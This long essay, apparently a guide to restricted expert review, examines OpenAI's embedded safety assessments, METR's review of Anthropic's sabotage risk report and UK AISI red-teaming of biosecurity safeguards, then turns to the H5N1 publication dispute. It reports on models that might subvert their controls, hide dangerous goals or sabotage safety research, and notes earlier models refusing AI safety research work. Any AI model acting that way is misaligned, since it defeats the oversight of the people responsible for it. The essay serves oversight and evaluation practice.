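On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Depending on the task, assessors may see saved versions of models from different stages of training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and may talk to the staff responsible (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Each organisation's agreement gives narrower access than this.

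| Assessor | Task | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved models, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A single run |
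| Transluce | Judge OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI decides on any request for more |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Internal models and systems | The work mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

Within the chosen run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for good results, METR sets its own priorities and decides what to search for. OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is smaller than METR had proposed. The two also provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but had not settled what it would cover.

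Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information from them for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but agreed not to withhold anything merely because it was unfavourable. That promise is welcome but hard to enforce, because Apollo can't read a withheld document to check whether it was unfavourable.

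Apollo's team may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, it must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule probably discourages the people Apollo would most want to hear from, such as an engineer who thinks a manager ignored a warning.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in the most detail. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December, and OpenAI must approve each of them after screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. They can use at least one model that OpenAI has not released, read models' raw reasoning and apply some of their own tests. They take no payment, but OpenAI supplies computing, devices and desks. If they disagree with OpenAI about access, they can appeal to its executives and then to the Safety and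 Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go to the committee directly. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Other reviewers should do the same, so that outsiders get a list of the gaps from somebody other than the sponsor. A longer assessment with broader access is due in early 2027.

AI companies have reason to fear that evaluators working inside their offices will carry secrets to a rival. Reuters reported in October that the measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure shrinks an already small pool of experts, but it is easier to defend than the first, because an observer learns which lines of inquiry the evaluators are pursuing and may inhibit the staff they talk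 to.

### The critics' case and OpenAI's reply

Critics said the terms broke Altman's promise. Von Arx complained that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use. Slack matters because colleagues discuss problems there before anybody writes an official document. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face inquiry until the company fired him, said OpenAI was quietly retreating from the promise. He has a grievance, but he knows better than most what the inquiry needed. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

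Another objection is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The blogger thezvi made this point in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but he welcomed the programme and thought the assessors were well chosen.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can ask the company to confirm what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, a manager at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review.

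The lack of standards explains why the four agreements differ, but it is a weak defence against the charge of a broken promise, because Altman himself used the phrase "employee-like access". OpenAI has a better argument on scope. An assessor with a precise task and the right records can learn more than one who has a week to look at anything, provided the assessor draws conclusions only about what the access covered.

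Apollo's task shows how difficult that will be. One of the four claims it is to assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single counterexample would refute this claim, but confirming it would require a complete record of how OpenAI's staff use the company's models. With access to only certain models over certain periods, Apollo can report at most that it found no attempts by those models during those periods.

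The access may prove even narrower. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI had limited the assignment to "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought this could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result. If Meinke is right, Apollo may have to report that it cannot tell much of what it set out to assess.

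## Getting comments back to the authors

Reviewers who find a gap or a fault have to raise it with the authors and get an answer. A journal editor can forward comments by email, but in a restricted review, a comment may itself contain a secret, and the reviewer who asked a question may not be allowed to read the answer. The secretariat and the sponsor should agree on a route for comments before anyone opens the report.

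### From the reading room to the authors

Comments that draw on classified material need the same protection as the material. Under the National Academies' *Derivative Classification and Marking Training* (2022), staff and volunteers must mark every document, including meeting notes and reviewer comments, with its classification level as soon as they create it. The Academies destroy or return unmarked papers seven business days after receiving them or after the committee meets, so a reviewer who forgets the marking could lose the comment. Cleared members write in notebooks that the security office issues and that stay in the secure area.

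According to the National Academies' *OSEC Frequently Asked Questions*, members normally may not take even unclassified notes during a classified session, because a mistake in marking them could lead to someone losing a clearance. The Academies have made exceptions only in limited cases, when the sponsor explicitly agreed. A reviewer who usually drafts comments at home should therefore book extra time in the secure area. Members who work with sensitive but unclassified material must use a dedicated online system, and they can't download files from it or share their login with an assistant.

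A company may let reviewers comment in its own shared document, as Anthropic did with METR. This is much easier, but reviewers should ask to keep a copy of the exchange in case they lose access when the review ends.

Next, the comment's writer must make the first check for restricted facts, comparing the comment with the marked source or with the sponsor's guide to what is secret. The Academies do not allow cleared members to rely on memory, and those in doubt must ask a security officer. A comment can give away a secret without stating it. In the Academies' training example, the two-hour length of a course is secret. A new document that describes the first half as one hour long is secret too, because a reader can double the figure.

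The same thing can happen in the invented hacking report, where the model solved six of the 32 visible tasks, or 18.75%. If a reviewer who has read the annex writes that the success rate on the eight withheld tasks was "twice as high", anyone can work out that the model solved three of them.

A second person should check each comment only for restricted facts, not for its merits. This person should preferably be a security officer, because an author may be tempted to treat criticism as a secret. US rules prohibit officials from classifying information to hide an error or prevent embarrassment.

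The secretariat then merges the comments into a numbered list. It can combine duplicates, but if two reviewers disagree, the authors should see both opinions. The merged list needs its own check, because unclassified facts can become classified when combined. In an example from the Academies' training, a report on a single failure in a military operation is unclassified, but two or more such reports in the same document are secret. If combining comments raises the classification, the secretariat must explain the higher marking on the document and mark each item separately, so that people can still use the unclassified comments on their own.

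Reviewers can criticise a powerful sponsor more easily when their names are removed from the comments. This offers little protection in a small panel, because if only two members have read the annex, the authors can easily guess who commented on it. The secretariat should keep a private record of who wrote each comment so that it can go back to the reviewer with questions.

The authors should answer every numbered comment and say what they changed in the text. They can decline a comment if they give a reason. If they cannot answer without revealing restricted material, they should say so and state the grounds for the restriction. The reviewer should decide whether an answer settles the comment, because authors tend to judge their own replies generously.

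If the authors and reviewers still disagree about the science, someone with full access who wrote neither the report nor the comment should settle it. A dispute about whether a fact is restricted has to go to the official or executive who controls the information. The panel can challenge that person's decision and record its objection, but it cannot release the fact.

### How a guess becomes restricted

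Suppose an uncleared reviewer of the hacking report, relying only on published research, writes, "I suspect that the withheld tasks involve equipment used in power stations." If an author who has the full text writes "correct" beside her comment, anyone who reads the log learns a restricted fact. The entry then needs the same protection as the annex, even though her words haven't changed. The secretariat may have to collect copies it has already sent out, and she may no longer be free to discuss her own idea.

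People can also confirm a guess without meaning to. An author who writes "wrong" beside three guesses and leaves the fourth blank has probably told everyone that the fourth is right. A security officer who locks away only one comment likewise suggests that the guess in it is right. Authors can also confirm a reviewer's guess by responding to it with a new warning about power stations in the public version, so the officer should check the revised text too.

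The National Academies tell cleared people who come across a leaked secret to say "No comment" and report it to the security office. A secretariat can adapt this rule by having the authors give the same reply to every guess, right or wrong, about withheld content.

The drawback is that the reviewer doesn't find out whether her worry matters. She can learn more by asking, "If any withheld task involves power station equipment, can we learn anything about it from the visible results?" The authors can discuss that question without confirming that such a task exists. A member with full access can also investigate it and consider the answer when judging the conclusion.

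### Three government routes

The National Academies send their study committees' reports to outside reviewers, so the authors in this case are the committee members.

1. When every author is satisfied with the draft, the reviewers receive it together with the committee's charge. The National Academies ask them to judge whether the evidence and arguments are sound, and not whether they agree with the findings.
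2. The reviewers send their comments to the institution. Two people represent it, according to Citro, Cohen and Coggeshall: a monitor from the Academies' Report Review Committee and a coordinator whom the responsible division appoints. The authors receive the comments without names.
3. The authors revise the draft and write a detailed response. They must respond to the comments but need not agree with them, as the National Academies (2016) put it.
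4. The monitor decides whether the new draft deals adequately with the comments, and can suggest further changes or recommend approval. The Office of Peer Review makes the final decision, according to the National Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work*. Classified information may require an additional institutional review.
5. The Academies can then release the report. Until this point neither the sponsor nor the public may see it, and afterwards the authors can make only minor editorial corrections.

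The monitor is the best part of this arrangement, because the authors can reject a comment but must satisfy the monitor, who is an outsider, that they dealt with it properly. The reviewers cannot check this themselves, because they do not see the final draft before release. The National Academies typically say so in the acknowledgment that names the reviewers, and add that the reviewers were not asked to endorse the conclusions. The reviewers must also keep their comments secret after publication, which lets them be frank but means that readers never learn whether the authors overruled a serious objection.

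The US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards works much more openly. It advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear power plants, in formal letters from the whole committee. Its *Bylaws* (2026) have a separate article on these official reports.

In 2015, for example, the committee reviewed changes to how the NRC oversees reactors. A subcommittee discussed them on 24 September. The full committee met from 7 to 10 October and sent its letter on 16 October. The NRC staff answered 40 days later, on 25 November, in *Response to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Report* (2015).

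The staff often answer point by point. A letter in the name of McCree, then the staff's executive director, quotes the committee's conclusions and responds to each. In another reply, Furstenau, the NRC's research director, told the committee that his staff had revised a report on methods for analysing human error and planned to incorporate the committee's remaining recommendations in other publications. Somebody has to check later whether the staff did so. Before disbanding, a one-off panel would need to ask the sponsor to name that person.

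The committee can also respond to the staff's answer. The NRC's *ACRS 2011 Letter Reports* lists each letter beside the date of the staff's answer, so anyone can follow the exchange. On 12 December 2011, for example, the committee responded to the staff's 28 October answer about an earlier recommendation, and the staff answered again on 16 January.

The NRC's *Participation by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* requires the commissioners to respond in writing within 90 days if the committee recommends a new rule. They must say whether they will implement, study or defer the recommendation, and give reasons if they reject or defer it. The NRC then publishes the recommendation and the response.

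The system still depends on staff sending the committee what it needs to see. Satorius promised in *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Review of Interim Staff Guidance* to remind NRC offices of their existing agreement with the committee, following a September 2014 memorandum about the committee's review of interim guidance. Some details may soon change. The committee briefed the commissioners in June 2026 on its continuing reforms and how it will work in future (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*).

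A panel that handles restricted material can adopt the deadline and the point-by-point reply. It would have to leave restricted facts out of its public letter and put them in an annex, which would make the exchange harder for outsiders to follow.

Britain relies more on good relations between advisers and officials. The *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021), which the government updated in March 2024, covers expert committees that help departments understand scientific information. Under the code, committees and departments should communicate openly, and both sides share responsibility for maintaining a good relationship.

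The *Principles of scientific advice to government*, an annex to the code, gives chairs a particular duty to keep lines of communication open with the department and its ministers. It also allows advisers to make their advice public, even when it appears to contradict government policy, "subject to normal confidentiality restrictions". A department that ignores a comment therefore risks public criticism. That risk is much smaller when the comment rests on restricted facts, because the adviser may not be able to explain the objection publicly. A British committee that reviews such material should agree with its department in advance on who will answer comments in writing, and by when.

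| Route | How comments reach the authors | What the authors owe in return | If the two sides disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies | Through the institution, without names | A detailed written response | The monitor judges the response, and the Office of Peer Review decides on approval |
| US reactor committee | In a public letter from the whole committee | A written reply, with a 90-day limit for proposed rules | The committee can write again, but the NRC decides |
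| UK committees | Through contact with the department | Open communication | The chair can approach ministers, and advisers can publish what confidentiality allows |

The Academies' monitor is the feature most worth copying for a restricted review, provided the monitor has full access. A monitor without full access could not tell whether a refusal to answer was justified.

### METR's exchange with Anthropic

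Private evaluators usually deal with the authors directly. On 11 February 2026 Anthropic gave a small team at METR the draft *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, including the text of its five proposed redactions. Anthropic also gave the team a draft review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team. METR asked for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points, some of which took several rounds of messages.

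METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February. Anthropic revised the report in response and returned it on 3 March. The next day, having had very little time to study the new text, METR submitted two reviews, one for each version, for Anthropic to approve before publication.

METR rated the reasoning and information behind each claim and said how much it agreed. It called issues "significant" if they created meaningful uncertainty about a claim but did not affect the report's key conclusion. It reserved "critical" for issues serious enough to make it disagree with that conclusion, and never used the label. METR could therefore agree with the key conclusion while finding significant issues with the argument for it.

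| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk from Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| The risk is also low for the other models the report covers | Significant issues | Not rated | Mostly agree |
| Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Significant issues, then sufficient | Sufficient | Mostly agree, then agree |
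| Its assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Sufficient | Uncertain |
| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

METR also rated Anthropic's claims that each of eight routes to disaster added little risk. It agreed with five and mostly agreed with the other three, which covered subtly poor work on safety research, tampering with training data, and sabotage of government decisions. For those three, it thought Anthropic relied too much on an alignment assessment that might miss the relevant tendencies.

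METR gave the "sufficient" ratings for information after reading the full report and questioning its authors, so the ratings do not show that an outsider could reach the same view from the public version.

Anthropic's revisions led METR to remove two of the eight significant issues and six of the 15 minor ones from its second review. Only the row about training changed in the ratings. METR had objected that Anthropic considered mainly reinforcement learning, although dangerous goals could also arise in other stages of training. The other significant issue it removed was that Anthropic had not clearly defined, in testable terms, the abilities a model would need for sabotage.

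METR published a list of the removed issues, which is good practice, but the list does not include what Anthropic wrote instead. One minor issue was that Anthropic had given no reasoning for its statement that poisoned training data "would struggle to compete" with ordinary data. A reader has to compare the two versions of the report to find out whether Anthropic supplied the reasoning or deleted the statement. When it published the reviews, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March text in substance. It promised another review if any further changes materially affected its opinions.

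METR also downgraded an issue from significant to minor after Anthropic gave it more information in private. The issue was that Anthropic had said so little about whether its training exercises rewarded seeking power. Anthropic told METR that people had looked at the 4% of exercises that the automatic check had missed and found them no more worrying than the rest, which "substantially reduced" METR's uncertainty. METR does not report examining those exercises itself, so its new rating depends partly on what Anthropic told it.

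The public learned what Anthropic had said in that case, but METR disclosed less about why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. METR had wanted more analysis of the cause, and it dropped the objection after Anthropic supplied some in private. METR did not publish the explanation, so readers cannot judge whether it was adequate.

Ideally, the authors add their private answers to the report, as Anthropic did once. After METR asked about the missing score on the test of rare misbehaviour, Anthropic added information to the March version, and METR removed the point from its review. After each private answer, a reviewer should ask whether the authors can publish it.

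### Recommendations on OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

OpenAI asked outside experts to comment on its gpt-oss experiment in 2025, while it could still change the method. The reviewers were METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They read an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier trial on another model. They could also question the paper's authors in a one-hour session.

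OpenAI limited what the reviewers could recommend. According to METR (2025), a recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk, improve either the tests or OpenAI's attempts to bring out dangerous abilities, and be something OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. Such a limit helps the authors meet a release date, but it excludes faults that take longer to fix. A secretariat should keep a separate list of comments about those faults so that nobody assumes they were resolved.

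Several of METR's 17 recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which the model has to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert benchmark on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. A model's ProtocolQA result could therefore decide whether OpenAI classed it as "High", its label for a dangerous level of ability. In response to the reviewers, OpenAI added training data on faulty procedures and a new test built from unpublished procedures. It still concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High.

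In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI says that it acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had labelled high urgency. It gave reasons for declining the other three urgent ones:

- **Giving the model several attempts and keeping the best, in every test.** OpenAI had done this in some experiments and expected little benefit from repeating the rest.
- **Dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria for High.** OpenAI agreed that the test was imperfect but said it gave a safety signal that no other test provided.
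- **Checking whether an open model could fill in the answers that closed models refuse to give.** OpenAI said its closed models already answered nearly all the harmless substitute questions in its tests, so the comparison would reveal little.

These are proper answers because a reviewer can dispute each one. The second also shows why a secretariat should not blend conflicting comments into a compromise. OpenAI had to choose between removing ProtocolQA, as one reviewer wanted, and doing extra checks on it, as METR wanted.

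OpenAI listed one of METR's recommendations as implemented, but METR counted it as only partially addressed. METR had asked for clear criteria for High and the reasons behind them. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process". When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds internally before the tests, but did not disclose them.

OpenAI's and METR's totals also differ. METR says OpenAI reported adopting nine of its 17 recommendations, but METR's table adds up to eight, probably because of the disputed one. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations from all reviewers, the others made five. Yet METR labelled only six of the 12 urgent ones, which leaves six for the others. OpenAI may have split or combined some recommendations. A shared numbered log could have shown readers where the counts diverged.

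The log may itself be sensitive. METR wanted to describe how OpenAI's paper changed between the early draft and publication, to show how OpenAI had handled METR's request for clear criteria. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because the company treats the content of unpublished drafts as confidential. Reviewers should therefore agree with the authors at the start whether they may publish what changed.

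### Weekly exchanges between UK AISI and OpenAI

When reviewers can test a system themselves, they can check a fix by attacking the system again. From May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked for ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the two teams met about once a week through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI tried again.

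UK AISI had access that ordinary attackers lack, including the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It wrote more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by changing how it enforced its rules or retraining the software that detects harmful requests. OpenAI sometimes built special versions of the system so UK AISI could test a suspected weakness more closely.

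UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding an attack that worked across the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. This is better evidence than a written assurance, but the account comes from OpenAI, which did not list the reports or say whether any weaknesses remained. Testers who spend months helping to improve a system may become less critical of it, so a different team should do the final assessment.

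Frequent contact also helps when a finding is urgent. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. It reported them at once, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Even a panel that normally sends its comments in one batch needs a quick, secure way to report urgent problems.

### A comment log for the invented report

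A comment log is a table of the reviewers' comments, the authors' answers and the resulting changes. The log for the hacking report could include these four entries. The secretariat has removed the reviewers' names, and each reviewer decides the status of their own comment.

| No. | Comment | Authors' answer | Change to the report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A password found a minute late counts as a failure. How often did this happen in the 32 visible tasks? | Twice | The results table now marks both late successes | Closed |
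| 2 | The model worked alone, although a criminal could help it | Accepted in part: there is no time for a new test | The conclusion now covers only a model working without human help | Closed |
| 3 | How many of the eight withheld tasks did the model solve, counting late successes? | Cannot be disclosed: hazardous | None | Open |
| 4 | "Cannot reliably carry out a serious attack" should be "did not do so in these tests" | Declined: the practice networks resemble real ones | None | Disputed |

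Comment 4 is a dispute about the science, so it goes to an arbiter with full access. The arbiter can check whether the withheld tasks include serious attacks and whether the results support the word "cannot".

The answer to comment 1 makes comment 3 more important. With six visible successes and eight withheld tasks, the panel had worked out that the model solved at most 14 tasks, two short of the 16 that would oblige the developer to strengthen its safeguards. Counting the two passwords found late, the model has eight visible successes and would reach exactly 16 if it also solved all eight withheld tasks. If the developer's promise counts only passwords found in time, the maximum is still 14, so the reviewer should first ask which rule the developer uses.

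If late successes count, the reviewer asks who decided that the total was hazardous, and why. The reviewer then submits a narrower question: "Did the model fail at least one of the eight withheld tasks, even counting late successes?" If the answer is yes, the model succeeded on at most 15 tasks, or 37.5%, which is below the threshold.

A "no" would reveal that the model solved all eight, so the sponsor may be most reluctant to answer when the true answer is "no". The reviewer can't treat a refusal as a "no", since some sponsors refuse every request. Instead, the secretariat asks a panel member with full access to count the successes and report only whether the total is below 16. If no member has that access, the secretariat asks the sponsor to let a trusted outsider do the count.

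If the sponsor refuses that too, comment 3 stays open in the log with each refusal and its date, and the panel writes in its advice:

> We could not rule out that the model reached the 40% threshold. The developer declined to disclose how many of the eight withheld tasks the model solved, or to let an independent person check.

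## Advising on whether restricted results may be published

Sometimes a sponsor asks a panel how much of the restricted material other people should be able to read. The panel then has to judge whether the text is sound and what readers might do with it. It also has to find out whether anyone can get the withheld parts to the people who need them. In 2011, a US advisory board advised journals to leave the details out of two bird flu papers. About four months later, in 2012, it advised them to print nearly everything.

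### The first review of the bird flu papers

The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. Two research teams funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, had altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted his team's paper to *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his to *Science*. The results could help health officials watch for a pandemic strain emerging in nature, but could also help someone make one.

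In October 2011 the government took the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of scientists, lawyers and public health experts. In 2005 the board had recommended full publication of research that recreated the 1918 influenza virus. This time it read the original manuscripts and held discussions that included influenza experts. Keim (2012), the board's acting chair, told a Senate committee in *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim* that the board had unanimously opposed full publication in November 2011. In a split vote, the members recommended redaction instead, which meant publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

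Board members explained their reasons in a *Science* article, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences and said the potential for public harm was "of unusually high magnitude". They knew that scientists normally publish their methods so that others can check the work, but thought doing so here would be irresponsible.

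The board could not give this advice to the journals directly. It advised the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH. HHS agreed and passed the recommendations to the authors and editors, as it announced on 20 December. The recommendations were not binding, and HHS had no power over the journals. HHS had once tried and failed to discourage a journal from publishing a paper that raised security concerns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*.

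According to NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012), the editors would consider leaving out the data only if flu researchers and the people who track outbreaks had a way to get the full results. The government said it was working on a system for this, but none existed yet.

### Why redacted publication failed

The lack of such a system was foreseeable. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reports that a researcher named Steinbruner had studied a similar scenario with colleagues about five years earlier. They concluded that the government would need a way to send sensitive results to a limited group of vetted users, and he says they told the board so, to no effect. Keim said that working out how to distribute the information was "not our job". That is fair, since an advisory board cannot run a secure network, but if its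 advice depends on one, the board should ask the sponsor who will build it and by when.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva, including the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read both the full and the redacted papers under tight security, so they could judge what the redactions achieved. Some participants thought that knowledgeable scientists could easily work out what was missing, because the methods were not new. This weakens the case for redaction, though less skilled readers might still have been unable to fill the gaps.

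The group decided that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers, given how urgently health officials needed the results. Nobody had settled who would qualify for access, who would decide, or how to keep the details confidential after sending them to laboratories around the world. The Congressional Research Service also asks who would store the restricted text and what would happen to a scientist who passed it on.

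Export law made the problem worse. The United States controls the export of information about certain dangerous pathogens, as well as the export of equipment. Even showing controlled information to a foreign scientist inside the United States counts as an export. A university president who had studied these laws explained in GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) that basic research is normally exempt, but only while the researchers share their results openly. When the two teams agreed to redact their papers, they lost the exemption and could no longer freely send the full text to colleagues abroad.

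Organisers obtained special licences from the American and Dutch governments so that foreign experts could read the revised papers at the board's March meeting. The experts saw only paper copies and had to hand them back. This arrangement works for a few people in one room, but a laboratory that monitors outbreaks would need to keep the data and compare it with new samples.

Restricting the results also risked offending the countries where the virus was spreading. Under a WHO agreement from 2011, countries share samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic and receive some of the benefits of the research in return. A country that had supplied samples but could not read the findings might stop sending samples.

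The Congressional Research Service thought the government might overcome the obstacles to controlled sharing with enough investment, since the government already runs systems for restricted documents and vets scientists who handle dangerous pathogens. But such a system takes a long time to set up, and two finished papers were already waiting to be published.

### The second review, in March 2012

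After the Geneva meeting, NIH asked for revised papers, and HHS called the board back for a closed meeting on 29 and 30 March. The members had much more information than in the autumn.

| | Autumn 2011 | March 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Original manuscripts | Revised manuscripts |
| Other evidence | Discussions that included influenza experts | Questioning of the authors in person, unpublished epidemiological data and a classified briefing |
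| Vote on Kawaoka's paper | Unanimous against full publication | Unanimous for full publication |
| Vote on Fouchier's paper | Unanimous against full publication | 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions after clarifications |

The authors had clarified several points. One author explained that, contrary to what many people had believed, ferrets that caught the altered virus through the air had not died of it. The majority thought the unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in the wild suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials recognise dangerous strains. The National Intelligence Council and the National Counterterrorism Center gave the classified briefing on the risk of misuse and the likely political effects abroad.

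In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the revised papers did not appear to give anyone the means to do harm in the near term. They also feared that other countries would accuse the United States of hiding useful health information. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper did give people the means to do harm in the near term. They doubted health officials could use the data soon, and worried that looking for the laboratory mutations would distract those officials from more important natural ones.

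The majority also wanted scientific clarifications in Fouchier's paper and said he should not add certain further information that would make misuse easier. A panel that approves a draft should always say which version it approved, because authors keep working after they submit it. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, later wrote that Fouchier had told the meeting about a newer finding that was not in the manuscript and might soon need its own review.

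The board's report went to Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, but NIH put it online before she announced a decision. Several members told CTV News that they had no chance to approve the final wording. This is a serious lapse when the vote is split, because both sides need to be sure that the text represents their reasons correctly. In April, Collins (2012) announced in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that he and Sebelius agreed with the board and had told the journals so.

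*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper at the beginning of May. Fouchier had to wait longer because the Dutch government was doing its own review and had kept its export restrictions in place. In April he told NPR that he had not yet sent *Science* his revised manuscript. Once he did, the journal would have a constitutional right to publish it, and the Dutch government wanted to prevent that. *Science* eventually published the paper. A panel that advises one government should therefore check whether the authors also need permission from another.

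### The dispute over the reversal

The board had plenty of new evidence, which is a good reason to change advice, but not everyone found it convincing. Thomas Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, opposed publishing Fouchier's paper. In *Biological Security* (2012), a hearing transcript from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, he pointed out that the altered virus killed ferrets under the same conditions as the natural one. He therefore saw no evidence that it would be milder in people.

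Osterholm objected to the process. In a letter that somebody leaked to the press, he wrote that officials had designed the agenda and chosen the speakers to produce the outcome that occurred, although he did not accuse them of a sinister motive. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarises his complaints. The experts who spoke about how easily others could repeat the work did the same kind of research themselves, so the board's decision would affect them. Nobody from the front line of H5N1 surveillance told the board whether the data would be of any use there. (CIDRAP's publisher is the research centre that Osterholm directed.)

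CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports that Amy Patterson, the NIH official who received the letter, rejected the charge point by point. She said the board had met to judge revised papers and new data, and had not been asked to reconsider its earlier advice. Members had received the draft agenda on 21 March, she said, and she could find no comments from Osterholm. She added that officials from the US Department of Agriculture and the WHO had represented surveillance experts.

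Osterholm said he had recommended several disinterested experts whom NIH did not invite, but Patterson said NIH had received no suggestions from him. A secretariat can avoid this kind of dispute by listing every proposed witness and explaining each refusal.

Keim agreed with part of the criticism. He told the senators that the witness list was biased, since the main speakers were the authors, who wanted their work published. He didn't think the bias mattered much, because scientists are used to questioning each other's claims and the board had questioned Fouchier for more than two hours. Such questioning is a good check on exaggerated claims, but it is less useful when evidence is missing, because even the toughest questions to a virologist will not reveal what a veterinary team in an affected country can do with the data.

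The classified briefing is harder to assess. Keim said it left many members with the impression that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse, while withholding the papers would probably damage fragile international health agreements. He thought this greatly affected the votes. But the briefers spoke at the "secret" level and the supporting information was classified higher, so the members "pretty much had to take this assessment on faith". Osterholm called the briefing useless, partly because it ignored the danger that careless researchers would repeat the work in unsafe laboratories. Patterson said many members found it thorough and helpful.

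The board could reasonably rely on intelligence agencies for information about what terrorists were planning. But the agencies had no special authority on whether a badly run laboratory might have an accident, which scientists on the board could judge at least as well. A panel in this position should ask the briefers what they did not examine and how confident they are. It should also ask the sponsor to let one or two members with a higher clearance read the supporting material.

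The most damaging complaint was about the options members believed they had. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, told NPR that the government had originally led them to expect a way of sharing the details with people who needed them. In March, he said, officials told them that legal and security obstacles made this impossible. Maher likewise reported, in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, that officials had in effect ruled out redaction, leaving full publication or none. In the board's own later, milder account, officials said they had not yet found a mechanism but were still looking, which made little practical difference for papers that needed an answer that week.

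The 12 members who voted for full publication were choosing between that and no publication, so some may still have thought redaction would be best. According to CTV News, one member said after the meeting that the board would have preferred to keep its original recommendation but had concluded that it was not feasible. If that is right, the reversal is weaker evidence about the danger of Fouchier's paper than the headline suggested. Four changed votes would have produced a majority against publication, and the published record does not show how many of the 12 voted for it because of the briefing and how many because redaction was no longer an option.

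The vote on Kawaoka's paper is easier to trust because the six members who voted against any publication of Fouchier's results all supported publishing Kawaoka's in full. They were willing to oppose publication, so they could have opposed his paper too if they had thought it equally dangerous.

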